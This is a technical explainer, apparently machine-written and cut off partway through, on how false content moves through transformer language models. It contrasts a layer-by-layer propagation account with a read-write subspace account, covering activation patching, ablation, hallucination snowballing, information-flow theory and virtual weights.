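# How errors move through transformer layers: the propagation account and the read-write subspace account

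## What counts as an error inside a transformer, and how is it traced?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models, which write text for chatbots and coding assistants. It turns a text into lists of numbers, changes those numbers in a series of steps called layers, and ends with a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The text it produces is sometimes false, and researchers who look inside the network to find out why describe what they see in two ways. In the propagation account, an error enters at one place and spreads through successive layers, much as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet affects every cell that depends on it. In the read-write account, parts of the network add vectors (ordered lists of numbers) to a shared store, and a false vector has an effect only where a later part responds to its direction.

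### A vector for every token

Most of these models are "decoder-only" transformers, which produce text from left to right. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, or embedding, for each one. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which the layers update in turn. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for inspecting and changing language models, describes this stream as a shared memory that each block updates. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small open model used in Akarlar's (2026) study of false outputs, *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, the vector has 1,536 numbers and passes through 28 layers.

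Each layer makes two additions to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at position *i* and layer *l* as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds. Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text. It has several heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The intermediate numbers are the MLP's neurons. Below, "component" means an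 attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. It keeps some of what it computed for earlier positions in the key-value cache, which attention uses at every later step, so that it doesn't have to compute it again.

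### Four things that people call errors

False content can enter through the prompt. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a word problem that states no price. When the question opened with "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. When the inserted clause was about Jones's birthplace instead, the model answered that the problem contained no financial information. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that the model Minerva-7B accepted a falsehood when the question took it for granted and asked about something else (the number of inhabitants of "London, capital of France"), but not when the prompt asserted it openly and then asked for the truth.

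In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured something similar by giving eight models 300 false premises, each presented once alone and once inside a routine task. Depending on the model, between 19% and 90% of the premises it corrected when they were presented alone went uncorrected inside the task. The task instructions discouraged unsolicited comment, so part of that figure may come from models following those instructions.

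False content in a prompt can also take the form of wrong worked examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models labelled texts with the labels systematically swapped, then a new text to classify. With 40 such examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was 0.28 lower than with correct labels. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that false sentences also affected Llama-3-8B's predictions on factual sentences that followed them.

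In all these cases, whether the output is an error is a matter of judgement. "Given that" can introduce a supposition, and it is fair to answer within it. But *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* also records outputs that attribute the invented premise to the source passage, which accepting a supposition does not require.

A model can also produce a wrong fact from a correct prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for a date and told to answer only if it knew, gave a different wrong date each time. The model may have lacked the fact. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines cases where the model gave substantial probability to the right answer but still output a token from another answer.

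An error can also be a wrong token that the model has generated and now receives as input. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built question sets on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to support it. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Many of the later errors therefore depended on the earlier text rather than on a lack of knowledge.

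Finally, some disturbances have no meaning, such as random noise or a numerical fault. A typo has almost none. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in the activations and weights of three open models across 13 tasks. Accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points.

Evidence about one of these kinds of error may not apply to another. A flipped bit can produce a vector unlike any that ordinary text produces. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell less when the fault struck the early or middle layers than when it struck the last three or four, which they attribute to self-correction in the layers that follow. A false premise, by contrast, is ordinary text. The network processes it with the same machinery as a true sentence, and the bit-flip result does not imply that later layers will remove it.

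The two kinds of error also allow different comparisons. A prompt with a false premise can be compared with the same prompt containing the true statement, but when a model recalls a fact wrongly from a correct prompt, the input contains nothing to correct. Akarlar avoided this problem by sampling the same prompt 20 times and comparing the right completions with the wrong ones. Of the 14 false-premise prompts, 13 gave at least two of each, compared with only 4 of the 14 plain factual prompts. These are small numbers from one small model, but they are a reason not to pool the two kinds of error.

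### Layers, positions and generation steps

The word "propagation" covers three kinds of movement. One of Akarlar's prompts is "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,". Whatever the false claim contributes to the vector at "Europe" passes from layer to layer at that position, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. Attention heads can also carry that contribution to later positions, such as the comma, but not to earlier ones. Once the contribution has influenced a generated token, that token becomes input for the next step, and the key-value cache keeps the traces of "Europe" available to all later steps.

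Comparing runs at only one token position can mislead a reader about how much they differ. Chen and colleagues compared runs of Qwen3.5-9B that corrected a false claim with runs that complied with it. At the token positions of the claim, the vectors in the two groups had a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer. At the last position of the prompt, the groups clearly differed, and they were furthest apart in layers 11 to 23.

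Chen and colleagues infer that the model registers the error in both conditions, which is slightly stronger than their data support. They found that the task wording hardly changed the encoding of the claim, but the encodings could still differ somewhat. For example, two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 differ by about 14% of that length. Whether such a difference matters depends on which later components respond to it.

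Akarlar's experiment isolates the generation axis. The right and wrong runs are identical until the model samples its first token. One step later, their output probabilities had clearly separated in 23 of 25 prompts. A map of the layers at that step also shows differences, but they result from the runs having different input tokens.

### Patching, tracing and ablation

To start tracing an error, researchers run the model with the error and again without it, using prompts of the same length, and subtract the second run's residual stream from the first's at each layer and position. The resulting difference vector shows where the two runs differ. A difference can be present without affecting the answer, so researchers intervene to find out whether it does.

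Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with a prompt about a landmark:

1. In the clean run the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the answer is "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations.
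2. In the corrupted run it receives "The Colosseum is in", and the answer changes to "Rome".
3. In the restored run it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen site, say the output of one MLP at the last token of the landmark's name, the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one. Everything downstream then runs as usual.

If "Paris" comes back, the activation at that site was enough to restore it. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of where restoration works. This kind of patching is called causal tracing. Meng and colleagues, who introduced it, used a prompt about Seattle's Space Needle and corrupted the embeddings of the subject's name by adding random noise with three times the spread of ordinary embeddings. The choice of corruption affects the results. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a peak two to five times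 as high with noise as with swapped names.

To compare sites, researchers put the result on a common scale:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{restored}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

*M* is the measure of the answer that researchers choose, often the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after restoring one site, then *R* is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5, and restoring the site has recovered half of the drop caused by the corruption. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, though a patch can produce values outside that range. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses this method, with added noise as the corruption and the probability of the correct answer as *M*, and reports *R* as a percentage. In the experiment of Meng and colleagues, noise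 lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the most effective single state recovered 8.7 of them, which makes *R* about 0.47.

The measure used to judge a patch's effect can mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started. They therefore prefer logit differences, but warn that a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like a recovery.

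Ablation needs only one prompt but is cruder than swapping in an activation from another run. The researcher removes a component's output from the Eiffel Tower run, by setting it to zero or to a value taken from other inputs, and checks whether the model still predicts "Paris" as strongly. One component may carry several pieces of information at once, for instance that the text is in English and that it states a fact, and ablation removes them all. Swapping in an activation from the Colosseum run changes only what differs between the two prompts. Setting an output to zero can also give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive, as *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting models that score other models' answers, warns about its own zero-ablation mode.

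### Two directions of patching

Patching a correct state into a wrong run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer. A researcher can also do the reverse and patch a wrong state into a correct run, which instead tests whether the right answer depends on the correct state that was replaced.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that a researcher who patches in only one direction can miss a component entirely. In the first circuit, the right answer needs both component A and component B. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, since B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the answer. In the second, either component is enough. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run fixes the answer, but corrupting A alone in the clean run does nothing, because B is still intact.

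If restoring a clean activation recovers the correct answer, that does not show that the answer originated there, because a late activation already reflects the clean versions of the earlier components that fed it. For example, restoring the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always recovers the answer completely, whatever happened in earlier layers, because the model computes its output from that state alone.

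In Akarlar's experiments, inserting a state from a wrong run into a correct one made the output wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, while the reverse patch corrected it in at most 33.3%. He takes the gap as a sign that wrong trajectories are easy to enter and hard to leave. He may be right, but each setting had only 24 trials, and the controls tested only the correcting direction. Unpatched reruns of these prompts were correct just 10.4% of the time, so even a small disturbance may be enough to make a correct run go wrong. Without a matching control for the corrupting direction, it is hard to know how much of the 87.5% the patch itself caused.

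### Where an engineer would look

This matters in practice because reducing false answers requires intervening at a particular place in the network. If an error enters and spreads, it makes sense to intervene early, before it has reached much else. Chen and colleagues follow roughly this reasoning when they add a "correction" vector to the residual stream at middle layers, before the response has settled into compliance. In Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%.

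If an error does harm only where some component reads it, that component is the better target, even if it is in a late layer. Halawi and colleagues found heads in late layers that attend to wrong labels in the worked examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples, with almost no loss when the examples were correct. However, such heads may also serve other functions. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found further groups of heads involved in handling false examples, and warns that zeroing heads of this sort could damage useful abilities, such as base-8 arithmetic.

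Neither intervention was designed to test one account against the other, and a false premise is a different problem from swapped labels. But the two lines of reasoning lead an engineer to different layers and different operations. Following the wrong one could mean spending weeks correcting a layer that the false content only passes through, or removing a head whose function another head then takes over.

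## What is claimed when an error is said to propagate through layers?

A researcher who says that an error propagates may be making one claim or several. Take Akarlar's prompt "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,". To say that its falsehood propagates through the network can mean any of the following:

1. The same content is present at successive sites. If a pattern in the residual stream at layer 5 represents "the Amazon is in Europe", a recognisable version of it is also there at layers 6 and 7.
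2. The content travels in order, so blocking it at an early site protects everything downstream.
3. Causal influence runs from step to step. The disturbance at layer 20 exists because of the one at layer 19, and so on back to the prompt.
4. A larger disturbance does more harm.

Saying that an error propagates through layers implies step-by-step causal influence, with errors in earlier layers causing errors in later ones. This influence can be absent even when every layer looks disturbed. For example, an MLP in layer 5 and an attention head in layer 20 might both respond to the embedding of "Europe", if it is still in the residual stream at both layers. Both outputs would then be wrong, but correcting the MLP's output would not correct the head's.

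The claim about blocking is stronger because it also requires that the error has no other route. Anyone who recommends correcting errors early relies on this claim. The claim that the content stays the same matters to a researcher who wants to trace "the error" and locate it at layer 12, but not to one who only wants to predict a wrong answer from an early disturbance.

Often only the metaphor of propagation suggests that larger internal changes do more harm. Researchers need this assumption only when they use the size of an internal change to measure danger, and there is evidence against doing so. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted ordinary text in six ways and compared the effects. In GPT-2, replacing 30% of the characters changed the generated text more than replacing 30% of the tokens did (0.88 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). But replacing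 tokens harmed the model's predictions more, raising its average loss from 3.9 to 8.6, compared with 7.2 for characters. When the share of replaced characters rose from 30% to 50%, the loss fell to 6.7. Random characters and typos also left the internal vectors least similar to those for clean text, though this is partly because misspelt words split into different tokens.

### Versions in use

The simplest version of the claim is that an error in one layer causes errors in later layers. *SymLoc* (2025) makes a claim of this kind, based on how much attention to negations, names and modifiers varies at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the standard deviation peaked near 0.17 at layer 2 and settled at 0.05 to 0.08 in deeper layers. *SymLoc* concludes that instability in layers 2 to 4 propagates through the residual connections and compromises later reasoning. That may be true, but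 measuring variance by layer cannot establish it, because variance would also be high early and low later if the early instability did no lasting damage.

Other researchers describe an error that accumulates with depth. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to detect hallucinated answers. Hallucinated and sound answers were easier to tell apart in deeper layers, which the paper calls consistent with misalignment that "accumulates through the forward pass".

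Better separation at deeper layers could also arise because the layers gradually make the distinction between true and false text explicit, whether or not any error is building up. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, so the full set of vectors at a deep layer cannot contain more information about whether the text is false than the full set at an earlier one. But a probe can extract that information more easily if later layers make it more explicit.

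A third version replaces the single sequence of layers with a graph of routes, along which false content can split, travel separately and rejoin. In this version, blocking one early site is no longer enough, because an engineer would have to cut every route to stop the error.

In Akarlar's version, a trajectory is drawn into an attractor, a region of states from which later steps keep leading to the same outcome. He defines these dynamics over generation steps, with each sampled token fed back into the model, and not over layers alone. This matters because a prompt passes through each of the 28 layers once and every layer computes a different function, whereas generation applies the same network repeatedly. The attractor version also conflicts with the idea that larger disturbances do more harm, since a large push that stays inside the region doesn't change the outcome, while a small one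 that crosses its boundary does.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes a third case, in which layers roughly preserve small deviations and no strong force restores the original course. Researchers therefore use "propagate" for errors that grow, errors that pull the model toward them, and errors that persist, so readers can't tell from the word alone which of these will happen.

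### Following the difference vector

The first way to make the account exact is to follow the difference vector defined earlier. Suppose the clean prompt has "Brazil" where the false one has "Europe". Write δ for their difference vector. Subtracting the update equation for one run from that for the other gives, at position *i* and layer *l*,

$$\delta_i^{(l)} = \delta_i^{(l-1)} + \Delta a_i^{(l)} + \Delta m_i^{(l)}$$

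where Δ*a* and Δ*m* are the differences between the two runs in what attention and the MLP add. This equation is exact and needs no theory of errors. A layer inherits the difference it receives, and its own components add to it or subtract from it.

The content of a difference between two runs can change as it passes through a layer. For example, in a residual stream of only two numbers, the difference entering a layer might be (1, 0). If the layer adds outputs that differ between the runs by (−1, 1), the difference leaving is (0, 1), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original. A researcher cannot tell by subtracting one run from the other whether this is the original error in a new form or a consequence of it, such as the model preparing to name a European city.

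Whether blocking an error is informative depends on which positions are restored. If a researcher replaces the vectors at every position after layer 10 with the clean ones, δ becomes zero and the rest of that forward pass is identical to the clean run. This holds for any network of this kind, so it is not evidence for the propagation account. The protection may not last beyond the next token, since the key-value cache still holds what layers 1 to 10 computed from "Europe" before the correction. If the researcher restores only the position of "Europe" after layer 10, the result can't be known in advance, because heads in the first ten layers may already have copied something to the comma, and the restoration does not undo that.

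For small differences there is a useful approximation. Let δ now stand for the differences at all positions together. Then

$$\delta^{(l)} \approx (I + J_l)\,\delta^{(l-1)}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and *J* is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the layer's additions change with its input. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* claims that layers roughly preserve deviations, which means that this multiplication has little effect on them. However, the approximation is for small differences and may not apply to exchanging "Brazil" for "Europe", which replaces a whole embedding.

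### Information that no single route carries

The second way is to track information instead of vectors. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) wanted to define what neuroscientists mean when they say that information about a stimulus flows from one brain area to another. Their model, a graph whose nodes send signals along edges at discrete time steps, also describes an artificial neural network. A "message" *M* enters at the start. To track a false premise, *M* could be 1 if the prompt contains the falsehood and 0 if it contains the true statement.

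They wanted their definition to have a property they call the Broken Telephone. If no edge carries information about the message at some moment, then no edge can carry it at any later moment.

The obvious definition lacks this property. Under it, an edge carries information about *M* if the mutual information between *M* and the signal on that edge is above zero. Mutual information, written *I*(*M*; *X*), measures how much an observer learns about *M* from seeing *X*. Venkatesh and colleagues refute this definition with a counterexample. Node A holds *M*, a fair random bit. Node C generates a second, independent fair bit, *Z*, sends it to A and keeps a copy. Then A sends node B the value *M* XOR *Z*, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match, and C sends *Z* to B.

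| *M* | *Z* (sent by C) | *M* XOR *Z* (sent by A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either edge into B, on its own, carries no information about *M*, because 0 and 1 are equally likely on it whatever *M* is. Anyone who sees both edges, including B, can recover *M* exactly by applying XOR to the two values. In symbols, *I*(*M*; *Z*) = 0 and *I*(*M*; *M* XOR *Z*) = 0, but the pair together gives one bit about *M*. On the obvious definition, the message therefore vanishes from the system and then reappears at B.

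Their solution is to ask what a signal reveals to someone who already knows some of the others. An edge *E* carries information about *M* at time *t* if there is some set *S* of other edges at that time for which

$$I(M; X(E) \mid X(S)) > 0$$

The set may be empty. In the example, a person who knows *Z* learns *M* from *M* XOR *Z*, so the edge from A counts, and the edge from C counts for the same reason. The definition has to allow any set of other edges, because knowing one other edge is not enough if the sender masks *M* with two random bits. Always using all the other edges fails if one of them carries a duplicate of *M* XOR *Z*, since a person who has the duplicate learns nothing more from the original.

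Under this definition, Venkatesh and colleagues prove that whenever a node's output depends on the message, an unbroken path of edges carrying information about the message runs from the input to that node. This firmly supports the core of the propagation account, since a false premise that changes the answer must be connected to it by such a path.

The trail is less informative than it sounds. It can include the edge from C, even though C generated *Z* without information about *M*. Nodes can also copy or drop information, so it is not conserved, and measuring how much took one route does not determine how much took another.

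The two formal versions give different results for this example. If a researcher changes *M* and keeps *Z* fixed, as in a matched pair of runs, the signal from A changes but the signal from C does not. The difference vector therefore marks only the edge from A, while the information-flow definition marks both edges. A researcher who looked only at differences would miss the signal from C, which B also needs. The example proves that a network could hide a message this way, but it is not evidence that transformers encode false premises like this.

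A trail of information also does not show that the information has any effect. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues point out in a follow-up, *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), that a neuron can carry a great deal of information while all its outgoing weights are zero, so that removing it changes nothing. Conversely, a neuron with no information about *M* can act as a gate that lets *M* through or stops it, so that removing it changes the output.

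Venkatesh and colleagues then tested whether larger flows predict larger effects in practice, by removing connections from trained networks one at a time. In networks with only three hidden neurons, removing connections with larger flows tended to change the output more, with a lot of scatter. In a network with five hidden layers of six units, trained on images of handwritten digits, the relationship was very weak. They suggest that a single connection hardly matters in a network of that size, and language models are far larger.

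### Drawing an error's path as a graph

Researchers now draw such graphs for language models. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, present a method that produces one for each layer. One of their examples is a prompt in which "river" makes clear which kind of bank is meant, but Qwen3-0.6B, another small open model, answers as if it were a financial one. The method works like this:

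1. At each layer, take the residual stream at the position where the model will predict the next token, and score every token in the vocabulary by multiplying this vector with the matrix that normally produces the logits.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tokens and merge word fragments into words. These words, such as "river" or "money", are the nodes, which Bhatia and colleagues call concepts.
3. For each concept *v*, find the prompt token whose vector at that layer scores highest for *v*. Replace that token with an unrelated one and run the model again. The edge from *v* to another concept *w* is the resulting drop in the probability of *w* as the next token.
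4. Follow the strongest edges and see whether they end at the right answer or a wrong one.

In symbols, the weight of an edge is

$$\Omega^{\ell}(v \Rightarrow w) = P(w \mid x) - P(w \mid \tilde{x}_v)$$

where *x* is the original prompt and the second term uses the prompt with the token for *v* replaced. If replacing "river" raised the probability of "finance" from 0.60 to 0.75, the edge from "river" to "finance" would have a weight of −0.15.

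An edge of this kind is causal evidence that a token in the prompt affects the probability of an output word. It is weaker evidence about anything in between, because the experiment intervenes only on the prompt, not on the concept *v* or the vector at layer *l*. The layer is used only to choose which token to replace. If "money" and "finance" both lead back to the token "bank", their edges to any other given word have the same weight, however differently the network uses the two concepts.

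A chain of edges also does not establish that influence passes along it. Suppose the graph shows an edge from "river" to "bank" and another from "bank" to "finance". The method obtained those edges by replacing two different tokens in separate runs, and neither run tests whether "river" influences "finance" through "bank". To test that, a researcher would have to change "river" while holding the internal representation of "bank" fixed. Bhatia and colleagues write that the method is "not a mechanistic decomposition", and warn that the size of an edge, and occasionally its direction, may depend on how they corrupt the prompt.

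They also measure drift by scoring how much of the vector's alignment is with concepts that fit the context. In the bank example, the concepts at layer 15 are still about rivers, but by layers 23 and 27 they are mostly about money. Across their test examples, the score at the final layer correlates strongly with errors (−0.86). This is less impressive than it looks, because the model computes its answer by multiplying the final vector by the same matrix. The maps of earlier layers are more interesting, but they show when the wrong meaning becomes readable at the answer position, which may be after its cause first appeared.

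### Where the account fits well

A transformer runs its layers in order. Within one forward pass, layer 20 cannot affect layer 5, so if a difference first appears at layer 5, no later layer can have caused it.

Errors can also be described as moving between positions in the text, through attention. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, planted false statements in short texts and compared two families of models trained on the same data: Pythia, which uses attention, and Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text. At the largest size, Pythia repeated the planted falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and Mamba in 566. The gap was far larger at 1.4 billion parameters, 648 against 186. How a network carries information between positions therefore seems to affect whether a falsehood in the text reaches the answer, though the two families differ in other ways as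 well. The worked examples in the prompt also told the models to answer only from the text, so they repeated the falsehood partly because they were following instructions.

The propagation account is most natural when a model's errors are fed back to it as text. This line of work began with Zhang and colleagues, who coined the term "hallucination snowballing". They asked yes-or-no questions that are too hard to answer in a single step, such as whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 and ChatGPT nearly always began with "Yes" or "No". GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. The error has a definite location in the text, where anyone can read it, and every later step takes it as input.

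*MedBench v5* (2026), a test of medical AI models, applies the same idea to conversations. Missing or late evidence mainly led models to keep unsupported claims and reuse them in later turns, rather than to produce more new ones.

Even in text, the falsehood itself may not be what spreads. Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases when asked the question on its own. The selection of answers also made a drop more likely, because the original answers were included only if the model had built on its mistake, while the new continuations did not have to meet that condition.

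The first stated fact clearly influences what follows, so the causal part of the account holds. But if the false content itself were propagating, we would expect the new falsehood to cause as many later errors as the old one. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) suggests instead that snowballing occurs when false text strengthens associations the model learned in training, much as mentioning "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. On this reading, the false text cues later errors that come from what the model had already learned.

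## What is claimed when components are said to read and write subspaces?

If false text causes later errors by strengthening associations the model already learned, the damage depends on which parts of the network respond to that text. The read-write account describes the network in terms of which parts respond to what. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave the account its standard form in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), while trying to work out how very small transformers compute their predictions.

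The read-write subspace account starts from the fact that every component in a transformer of the usual design adds its output to the residual stream. It then claims that in trained models, each component uses only a few of the stream's directions, particular components are matched to each other, and content in a direction a component doesn't read has no effect on that component. These further claims could be false, or true of only some components.

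### The residual stream as a sum

Applying the layer update repeatedly, from layer *l* back to the start, gives

$$h_i^{(l)} = e_i + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left( a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)} \right)$$

where *e* is the embedding at position *i*. After layer 10 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vector at "Europe" is therefore the sum of 21 vectors: the embedding, ten attention outputs and ten MLP outputs. Each attention output is itself a sum with one term per head. Textbooks usually join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by a single output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same answer.

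Nothing in the sum rescales or rotates an earlier term, so a vector that an MLP adds at layer 3 is still one of the terms at layer 20. Elhage and colleagues write, "Once added, information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it." To delete a vector, a later component has to add its opposite. If layer 3 adds (2, 0) and layer 9 adds (−2, 0), both terms are still in the sum, but they cancel. They saw hints of such deletion in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

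On this account, false content stays at the position where a component wrote it, and a component fifteen layers later can read it directly, without the layers in between passing it on. If no later component reads its direction, the content can remain there until the last layer without affecting anything.

The account uses directions because single entries in the vector have no meaning of their own. An engineer could rotate the residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads or writes it to match, and get exactly the same outputs.

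### How an attention head reads and writes

In GPT-2 small, a residual stream vector has 768 numbers, and each head works with 64 at a time. The head does the following:

1. It multiplies the vector at the current position by a query matrix, and the vectors at that position and every earlier one by a key matrix. Each result has 64 numbers.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives every position a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
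3. It multiplies the vector at each position by a value matrix, again giving 64 numbers, and averages the results using the weights.
4. It multiplies the average by an output matrix, which restores the length to 768, and adds the result to the stream.

Leaving out a constant scale factor and the normalisation that comes before each read, the scores and the write are

$$s_{ij} = h_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, h_j \qquad\qquad \text{write}_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j$$

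where *A* holds the attention weights. The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. What the head copies from a position depends only on the product of the output and value matrices, the OV circuit. The head's choice of where to read is therefore separate from what it copies.

Everything the head copies passes through its value matrix, which maps 768 dimensions to 64 and so sends a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero. The head cannot copy false content that lies entirely in that subspace, but the content can still affect where the head attends if the query or key matrix reads it.

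Keeping the two circuits separate can also produce errors from correct input. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". Its OV circuit then adds the same vector in both places, which makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. So the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They found many such cases in one-layer models, and presume that other components partly mask them in larger ones. The fault is in the head's weights and no false content entered the network, so the propagation account has no earlier error to trace.

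### Virtual weights and composition

Since the stream only adds, the direct effect of one component's output on a later component's input is the product of two weight matrices:

$$W_{\text{virtual}} = W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}}\, W_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}$$

Elhage and colleagues use the term "virtual weights" for the product of an earlier component's output weights and a later component's input weights. They use virtual weights to expand a model into separate paths from input to output. If the product is zero, the later component receives nothing directly from the earlier one, however large the write. A large product connects the two even when many layers lie between them.

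Two heads can connect in this way through the later head's values, keys or queries. Suppose an early head has written a vector at the comma after "Europe" that represents the false location. In value composition, a later head attends to the comma and copies that vector onward. In key composition, the vector changes how strongly later positions attend to the comma. In query composition, it changes which earlier positions the comma attends to.

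The false vector moves to a new position only in value composition. Through keys or queries, it changes where a head attends, so the head might copy content that is true but irrelevant, or fail to copy relevant content. In that case, a researcher looking for traces of the false location at later positions would find none, even though the false location had caused the error.

The best-known example of key composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If the text contains "Jones sells" and "Jones" appears again, an early head has already written information about "Jones" at the position of "sells". The induction head reads that information through its keys, attends from the second "Jones" to "sells", and raises the probability of "sells" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in a two-layer model. A bug in their software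 at first made composition look rarer in that model than it was. Their corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to several recent tokens.

An MLP neuron reads along a single direction, given by its input weights, and writes along another, given by its output weights. Virtual weights describe the connection from one neuron to the next, but matrix multiplication can't extend them through a neuron, because its activation function is non-linear. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLPs and called this a major weakness, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

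### Measuring how well a writer and a reader match

The entries of a virtual weight matrix depend partly on how large the two components' weights happen to be. To compare connections across a whole model, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the coupling coefficient

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

*W* is the writer's output matrix and *R* is the reader's input matrix. The Frobenius norm, marked *F*, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two neurons, *C* is the absolute value of the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Elhage and colleagues used the same score for pairs of heads, and Wang extends it to neurons, the embeddings and the final matrix that produces the logits.

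Take a residual stream of four numbers and a neuron that writes along (3, 4, 0, 0), a vector of length 5. Three possible readers give these results:

| Reader | *RW* | *C* | *C*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that reads (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 / (1 × 5) = 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Neuron that reads (4, −3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component that reads all four directions equally | (3, 4, 0, 0) | 5 / (2 × 5) = 0.5 | 0.25 |

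Wang proves that if the writer's directions were rotated at random, the average of *C*² would be exactly 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the stream vector. This holds for any reader, because a random rotation spreads the writer's output evenly over all *d* dimensions on average. The chance level of *C*² is 0.25 in this example and 1/768 in GPT-2 small, where it corresponds to a *C* of about 0.036.

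The reader in the last row of the table receives the whole vector but still scores exactly at chance, because it isn't selective. A score near chance is therefore not evidence that a component misses what another one writes, though a score of zero is, at least for the direct connection.

Researchers also disagree about whether the score should weight directions by how strongly a head amplifies them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the subspaces without that weighting. Wang keeps it because strongly amplified directions matter more to what gets through. The weighting seems right for estimating how much of a false vector a component reads, but the subspaces are enough to tell whether the component can read it at all.

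### Superposition and cross-talk

A network has far more components than its residual stream has dimensions, so its neurons cannot all have a direction to themselves. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer transformer whose MLPs each have four neurons for every dimension of the stream. At layer 25, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again.

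Superposition is the usual explanation for how models store many more than *d* features in *d* dimensions. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and a model can store a feature along each one. Because these directions overlap slightly, a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present.

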